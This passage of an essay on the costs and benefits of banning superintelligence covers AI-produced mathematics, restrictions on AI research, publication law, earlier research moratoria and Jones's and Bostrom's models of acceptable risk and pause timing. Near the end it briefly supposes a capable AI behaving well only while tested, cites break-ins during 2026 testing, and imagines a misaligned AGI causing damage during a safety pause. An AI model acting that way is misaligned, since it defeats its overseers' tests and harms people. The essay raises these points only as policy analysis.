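OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Those 17 are 2.4 per cent of the total, but the true share with errors may be higher, since nobody has checked every manuscript. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found the problems in its own audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*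 (2026) credits outside experts.

By late November, Lean proofs still covered less than half of the main results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 number theory manuscripts and thought seven were relevant. Only one of those seven had a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a colleague found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

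Even so, it is hard to see which specialised system could have replaced OpenAI's model. Google DeepMind's mathematics systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but those problems are far easier than research. Without AI, people might still have solved some of the research problems later. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to release a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of an AI proof. In November, an Anthropic mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared with other mathematicians a 900-page draft proof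 written without AI. Mathematicians have not finished checking it.

In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the mathematical physicist Edward Witten says that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, a shortage of skilled labour delayed the proof, and AI can supply that labour quickly.

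Witten also doubts that the result will change how physicists work, so a delay might have done them little harm. Other results are already useful. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture spared him technical difficulties, though he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

A ban's effect on this work would depend on its wording. The MIRI agreement exempts existing models, but the Sanders–Casar pause would prevent companies from deploying large models they hadn't yet released, such as the one behind the October manuscripts. Developers might instead build a powerful model for mathematics alone. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that mathematical skill carries over to little besides similarly abstract work, such as programming. If so, a specialised model could bring many of the same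 benefits. But AI research also needs programming and mathematics, so even that model might count as a precursor.

### The cost of restricting research itself

The MIRI agreement would also prohibit research that greatly improves general-purpose AI or reduces the compute it needs. Scher and colleagues call these restrictions "narrowly targeted", with some justification. They estimate that tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI research. UNESCO counted nearly nine million researchers worldwide in 2018, so even 50,000 people would be less than 1 per cent of the total.

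A ban would affect more scientists than the researchers it restricts, because many others use their methods. AlphaFold 2 relies on attention, the central technique of the transformer. AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion, a method that was already popular in image generators. A ban on new general methods could therefore slow drug design ten years later, even though the agreement permits drug research.

The agreement would probably end much of the work on new model designs, better training procedures, artificial training data and ways for models to learn general reasoning. A faster statistical method for fitting very large models might help geneticists as well as AI developers. A neuroscientist who discovered how a child learns a word from one example might also have found a way to train AI with far less data. Officials would have to decide whether to let people publish such findings, and some scientists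 might avoid these subjects rather than risk having their work prohibited.

Even pure mathematics could raise the problem. The standard method for multiplying two large matrices, or tables of numbers, with *n* rows and columns takes about *n*³ steps. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a claimed result from October that about *n*^2.25 steps are enough. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), OpenAI announced in November that it had also proved that no method could achieve a lower exponent.

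For matrices with 10,000 rows, the difference in exponents alone would cut the work a thousandfold. The formula omits constant factors that could cancel the whole gain, and theoretically fast methods of this kind have often been useless in practice. But a practical version could greatly reduce the computation needed for scientific simulations, and would also reduce it for AI training, which consists mostly of multiplying matrices. The MIRI agreement seems to restrict this kind of saving.

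A ban would also hinder alignment research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours those they prefer, began partly as a way to make AI follow human intentions. Because it also helped turn language models into popular products, an official enforcing the research ban might have had good reason to stop it.

Researchers could still study existing models and make small changes to them without permission, which would allow a lot of useful work, such as tracing how a model reaches its answers. But they couldn't easily test whether a method that works on today's models also works on slightly stronger ones. Under the MIRI agreement, lifting the ban requires progress in alignment, so this restriction could make the ban last longer. The agreement's exception for safety tests would help if Washington and Beijing agreed to use it. Supporters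 of the ban answer that building the stronger models is the danger they want to avoid.

### Could the United States forbid publication?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it very hard for the government to block a publication in advance. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The best precedent for restricting technical information is a 1979 case over an article in the magazine The Progressive.

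The journalist Howard Morland used unclassified sources and interviews to figure out how a hydrogen bomb works, and wrote an article about it for the magazine The Progressive. In March 1979, the government sued under the law on nuclear secrets, and a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred publication, fearing that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. In September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper printed a letter with similar information. The government dropped the case, and The Progressive ran the article in November. The appeals court never decided whether the order was constitutional.

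A ban on AI papers would be harder to defend than one on Morland's article, which concerned a single weapon that had existed since the 1950s. A paper on training methods usually contributes only a little to a system that nobody has built. Courts have generally wanted proof of direct and immediate harm before stopping a publication. They have also begun to treat computer code as speech. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled in favour of a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, but the court withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never happened.

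The government could more easily defend regulating training runs, which are actions, or attaching conditions to its own research grants. It could then limit much of the work without forbidding anyone to describe it.

AI may also make partial secrecy less effective. In November, the physicists reviewing OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof released its Lean code but withheld the 1,147-page explanation. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post that accuses OpenAI of exaggerating the result, reports that within hours other groups began using AI agents to write their own explanations.

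If a ban kept work on AI secret, researchers would also find it harder to catch errors in one another's work on safety. Hansen's team could find the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof because OpenAI had published both the paper and the code.

### What earlier moratoria cost

Governments and scientists have restricted promising research before.

| Restriction | Length | What it stopped | Effect |
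|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | About 7 months | Some experiments that moved genes between organisms | No clear lasting delay |
| US limits on stem-cell funding, 2001–09 | About 7½ years | Federal money for work on new embryonic stem-cell lines | US research fell 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level, mostly in the early years |
| US gain-of-function pause, 2014–17 | About 3 years | Federal money for work that could make certain viruses more dangerous | 21 projects stopped, 10 of which soon resumed |

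In July 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone experiments that might, for example, make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. A conference at Asilomar in California ended the moratorium the following February and recommended safety precautions instead. By 1978, scientists had made human insulin in bacteria, and American regulators approved it in 1982.

The rules that followed may have caused more trouble than the moratorium. In 1978, a Harvard group had to take its insulin research to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech avoided the strictest rules because it made the insulin gene chemically instead of taking it from human cells. This suggests scientists can sometimes work around a restriction, but AI researchers might also get around a ban by finding methods it doesn't cover.

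The effects of the stem-cell policy are the best measured. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared publications that built on early stem-cell discoveries with those in a similar field. American output fell well below expectations after 2001, then largely recovered as leading universities and foreign collaborators did more of the work. The policy restricted only federal money, so private donors and states could also fund the research, and California's voters approved $3 billion for it in 2004.

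The gain-of-function pause affected so few projects that its harm to biology as a whole would be very hard to detect. It, too, left scientists free to look for funding elsewhere.

These examples probably understate the harm a ban on AI research would do. An international ban lasting decades, with criminal penalties, would leave no other country or donor to continue the work. It would also cover a technology that scientists in almost every field use. The recombinant DNA moratorium could end quickly because biologists could contain their experiments and study the hazards, but nobody has an equally good way to test a superintelligence. However, the MIRI agreement would let scientists keep the models they already have.

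### Putting a number on delayed cures

About 60 million people die each year. No one knows what share of those deaths treatments developed with better AI would prevent. If the share were 1 per cent, a one-year delay would result in about 600,000 additional deaths, and a ten-year delay in about 6 million. If it were 0.1 per cent, a ten-year delay would result in about 600,000.

The percentage should also include only treatments that depend on the AI a ban would prevent. If existing models and specialised tools could deliver half the benefit on time, the loss would be half as large. The cases above suggest that this share varies widely. Specialised models have done best in predicting protein structures, while a frontier model saved weeks or months in the enzyme search. Mathematics depended most on a frontier model but has the weakest connection to medical treatments.

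Long clinical trials don't necessarily reduce the harm a ban would do, though people often argue that trials, which commonly take several years, would limit AI's benefits anyway. If every drug spends eight years in trials, one that scientists discover ten years late still reaches patients ten years late. The harm is smaller only if trials are so scarce that the extra discoveries would have had to wait for one. In that case, hospitals and regulators would at first save more lives by running more trials than developers would by training better models.

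An estimate must also include how many patients would get the treatment and how much longer they would live. Postponing six million deaths by five years adds 30 million years of life, while postponing them by forty adds 240 million. It is plausible that some people would die earlier under a ban, but any specific number is a guess until someone can show which treatments would come from better models, and when.

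## When is delay worth its cost?

A ban on superintelligence would deprive people of income and medical treatments, but it might lower the chance that AI kills them. A few economists and philosophers have built simple models to compare these losses with the reduction in risk. The largest risk of extinction they find worth accepting ranges from about 2 to 97 per cent. Most of that difference comes from their assumptions about the value of extra money and years of life.

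### Wealth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, asked how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for much faster growth. His answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people grow richer. He starts from a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American, or $250,000 for each remaining year. That is roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. In one version of his model, a person's welfare in a year is

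7 − 1/*c*

where *c* is consumption and 1 is today's American average. Welfare today is therefore 6. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, doubling it again raises it to 6.75, and no amount of money can raise it above 7.

Suppose AI offered unlimited wealth but might kill everyone. If life at today's income is worth 6 and life with unlimited wealth is worth 7, someone who would otherwise stay at today's income should accept the gamble only if the chance of death is below one in seven, or about 14 per cent. At exactly one in seven, the gamble is worth six-sevenths of 7, which is 6, the same as declining it. But people would grow about 2 per cent richer each year without AI, so AI would add less, and Jones's limit falls to 7.1 per cent.

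People could accept a greater risk from AI if it also lengthened their lives. If AI halved the death rate from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, life expectancy would double from 100 years to 200. Jones discounts future welfare by 1 per cent a year, which makes the longer life worth a third more than the shorter one. A 75 per cent chance of the longer life is then worth as much as the shorter life for certain, so a person could accept a 25 per cent chance of losing everything for the extra years alone. The table gives the largest risk worth accepting in each case.

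| Welfare added by each further doubling of consumption | 10% growth a year | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones finds the top row unappealing because if each doubling of income were always worth as much as the last, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for unlimited wealth. He notes that economists mostly use assumptions like those in the lower rows. On those assumptions, growth alone justifies very little risk, and the strongest argument against delay is that it would postpone medical benefits.

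In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) later concluded that spending at least 1 per cent of output each year on reducing the risk from AI is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact figure. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head.

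If AI would have added one percentage point a year to growth, a ten-year ban would cost about 0.6 years of today's output. By Jones's valuation, the ban would be worth that cost if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.6 percentage points. If Amodei is right and AI would add ten points a year, the ban would have to lower the risk by about 8 points. That figure is probably too high, because most of the lost income would have gone to people who were already much richer. But neither figure includes lost medical advances.

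### Longer lives for people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives those medical advances far more weight. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks what would be best for people now alive, leaving future generations aside. Since all of these people will eventually die without superintelligence, he compares developing it to having a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease.

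Let *p* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone. Launching it now gives people a longer expected life than never launching it if

(1 − *p*) × expected life with superintelligence > expected life without it

Bostrom assumes that the average person has about 40 years left and that superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *p* is 90 per cent, launching gives an expected 140 years, far more than 40. Launching and not launching give the same expected years when *p* is about 97 per cent.

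This result depends on the 1,400-year lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. Discounting matters almost as much. If each future year is worth 3 per cent less than the one before, the 1,400-year life is worth about 33 of today's years and the 40-year life about 18, so the limit falls to 44 per cent. And if existing models and specialised tools could deliver some of the same medicine, life without superintelligence would be longer and the limit would be even lower.

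### How long to wait

Delay is usually a third option besides building AI now or never, because researchers may be able to make it safer in the meantime. Jones left this possibility out of his 2023 model. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include it in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* and later corrected an error in his code. With the corrected code, the best choice in the extended model is a pause in some cases.

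Suppose the risk is *p* this year and would be *p*′ next year, and that waiting a year loses a share *s* of the value of a successful launch. Launching now is worth 1 − *p*, and launching next year is worth (1 − *s*) × (1 − *p*′). Waiting is better if

*p* − *p*′ > *s* × (1 − *p*′)

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the risk falls by more than *s*, the share of value lost by waiting, after *s* is discounted for the chance that the launch would have failed anyway. For people now alive, *s* is about 2.5 per cent, since about one in 40 would die during the year. This version of the rule ignores the year of ordinary life that everyone else gains, because it is tiny compared with 1,400 years.

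If the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety research halves it every year, the rule favours waiting three years:

| Year of waiting | Risk before and after | Fall in risk (points) | Value lost (points) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% to 10% | 10 | 2.3 | Wait |
| Second | 10% to 5% | 5 | 2.4 | Wait |
| Third | 5% to 2.5% | 2.5 | 2.4 | Wait, just |
| Fourth | 2.5% to 1.25% | 1.25 | 2.5 | Launch |

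If research instead removes only a hundredth of the remaining risk each year, the first year of waiting lowers it from 20 per cent to 19.8. That gain of 0.2 points costs about 2 points of value, so the rule favours launching at once. Bostrom's own calculation treats time as continuous, which shortens the three-year wait to 2.6 years. His best waiting times include these:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
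|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A short wait is best when safety research progresses either very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. In Bostrom's model, even someone who thinks that superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone should therefore launch it immediately if they also think safety research is nearly hopeless. With Bostrom's 3 per cent discount rate, the same person should wait 29 years. The model is a poor basis for deciding to launch superintelligence, because its recommendation changes so much with a small change in how much people care about the distant future.

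### Counting future generations

More than two decades earlier, Bostrom (2003) asked the same question in *Astronomical Waste*, but considered everyone who might ever live. He estimated that each second's delay in settling our region of the universe loses the potential for at least ten trillion lives that its stars could support. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a year's delay loses only a tiny share of all potential future lives, while extinction loses all of them. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

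The marginal rule is the same, with a much smaller *s*. If the future lasts a billion years, a year's delay costs a billionth of its value. This ignores the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague, destroys humanity in the meantime. If other dangers had a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so each year, and superintelligence would end them, *s* would be about 0.1 per cent. The best waiting times, starting from a risk of 20 per cent, then vary enormously:

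| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Only people now alive count | Future generations count, other dangers of 0.1% a year | Future generations count, no other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 years | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1% | None | About 80 years | About 1,400 years |

When progress in safety is slow, the best time to launch superintelligence depends mainly on whom we count. Slow progress is a reason to launch at once if we count only people alive today, but a reason to wait for many generations if we also count future people.

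Bostrom's two papers are consistent. He had already written in 2003 that anyone concerned only with existing people would have to balance safety against speed, since those people will die if technology comes too late.

A democracy could hardly ask its citizens to wait 1,400 years for the sake of people who may never exist. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object to this kind of appeal to future people because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people now alive. They show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more to prevent catastrophes. Jones's later paper supports this conclusion for AI, but it is easier to justify spending more on safety than a ban lasting decades.

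### What an abrupt transition changes

In a fuller version of his model, Bostrom assumes that researchers would learn fastest after someone has built AGI but before its release, when they could study the real system and use its abilities in their work. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first three or four months, then at 25 per cent a year for another year. This would cut a 50 per cent risk to about 26 per cent. If research before AGI removed 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the same reduction would take almost 13 years.

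Bostrom therefore recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A ban on precursors would instead stop developers before they reached AGI.

His advice depends on the transition from AGI to superintelligence being slow, or at least easy to halt. If an AGI could turn itself into a superintelligence within weeks, researchers would lose most of the period in which he expects them to learn fastest, and would have to do the work beforehand, at the slower pace. Starting from a 50 per cent risk and ignoring discounting, the marginal rule favours pausing for 1.3 years after AGI if researchers get the fast period, and waiting about nine years before AGI if they do not. An abrupt transition is therefore a reason to pause earlier and for longer, as supporters of a ban on precursors propose.

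But the pause is worthwhile only if safety research makes progress without an AGI to study. If the research removed 1 per cent of the risk a year instead of 5, not pausing would be best under the rule. The MIRI agreement would make progress in safety research harder by limiting experiments on stronger models.

Bostrom's model also places the risk of an AI catastrophe at the moment of launch, which assumes that an AGI is harmless while its developers study it. The break-ins of 2026 count against this assumption, because they happened during testing. A misaligned AGI might do its damage during the pause meant to make it safe.

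A ban can also create an overhang that makes a later transition more abrupt. The risk might then be higher after the wait than before it, in which case no value of *s* would justify waiting.

### Risk without consent

Unlike a patient who can refuse an operation, nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that killed everyone. In a discussion published with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that the comparison with surgery leaves the decision to a planner and ignores the patient's wishes. Besides more years for themselves, people may want their children to live happily or the world not to end. Bostrom replied that his analysis can inform a choice without settling who should make it. That answers the objection about the planner but leaves open what happens if most people say no.

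People's interests also conflict. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and halves each year. Someone who can expect to live another ten years does best if the launch comes in about eight months, while someone with 60 years left does best if it comes in about three years. Jones and Bostrom both expect poorer people to accept more risk, because they have more to gain. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. This assumes that the worst off would share in the benefits, but a company or government that controlled a superintelligence might not let them.

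Future people cannot consent either. Another reader pointed out that earlier generations who reasoned like Bostrom's model would have staked everything on slim hopes of immortality, and we would probably not exist. Bostrom treats the interests of living people as only one part of a more complicated moral view. His 97 per cent is therefore the risk at which launching stops lengthening the expected lives of people now alive, and reading it as a level of risk society should accept would be a serious mistake.

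Jones acknowledges a related gap in his model, which treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse than that and would set lower limits than his.

### Probabilities that nobody knows

Jones calls the yearly risks in his simplest model "completely made up", and small changes in them can change the result greatly. Suppose AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year and each doubling of income is worth as much as the last. If using AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, the best choice in his model is 40 years of growth, which would make people 55 times as rich and carry a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the best choice is never to start.

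The marginal rule depends on how quickly safety research lowers the risk, which is even harder to estimate. Nobody has measured this, and anyone who can't tell a 20 per cent risk from a 10 per cent risk couldn't detect a fall from one to the other.

Bostrom proposes basing the decision to launch on test results. He supposes that developers don't know which of seven levels, from 1 to 99 per cent, their AGI's risk is at, and that they test it each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. A dangerous system is more likely to fail. In one example, in which AGI is five years away, the best fixed pause after reaching it is 1.3 years, and the average risk at launch is 20 per cent. If the launch depends on test results, the average pause rises to 3.2 years and the risk falls to 17 per cent. In another example, testing shortens the average wait by about two years.

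This supports rules that respond to evidence over bans with a fixed date. But Bostrom assumes that test results aren't faked, and a capable AI might behave well only while people are testing it. Even with the tests, the best choice under his model is to launch a system with about a one-in-six chance of killing everyone.

### Bans that never end and bans that fail

A pause might also become permanent. Bostrom compares the decision to launch with getting into cold water, which a swimmer can always put off for another minute. Each generation of healthy leaders might likewise prefer to leave the risk to the next. He thinks an international ban is especially likely to last too long, because development could not continue elsewhere.

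For someone who values future generations, a permanent ban would be almost as bad as extinction. Bostrom's 2003 definition of an existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential. Suppose a ban would lower the risk of extinction from 20 to 5 per cent. The chance of a good outcome would rise from 80 to 95 per cent, but only if governments later lifted the ban. If there were more than about a 16 per cent chance that they never would, it would be better not to impose it.

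That comparison is somewhat unfair to bans, because people can repeal a law after a century but cannot undo extinction. A ban is permanent only if every later generation keeps it. For people who are already old, though, a 30-year ban is effectively permanent.

Bans can fail in different ways. If the ban holds but safety research stalls, people suffer all the losses from waiting and gain nothing. If somebody secretly builds superintelligence anyway, the delay is short and people lose little by waiting, but the builder may be more reckless than the companies that obeyed. In the example where a year's wait lowers the risk from 20 per cent to 10, the net benefit of waiting is about 8 percentage points. If a failed ban would instead raise the risk by 5 points, the ban is worth trying only if it has at least a 39 per cent chance of holding.

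Bostrom lists other ways in which a pause could backfire, including a recession, a shift of AI work to the military, and an enforcement system that grows into tyranny. He is more favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because it ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that today's leads are only a few months, which is shorter than most of the waits that are optimal in his model when the risk is high.
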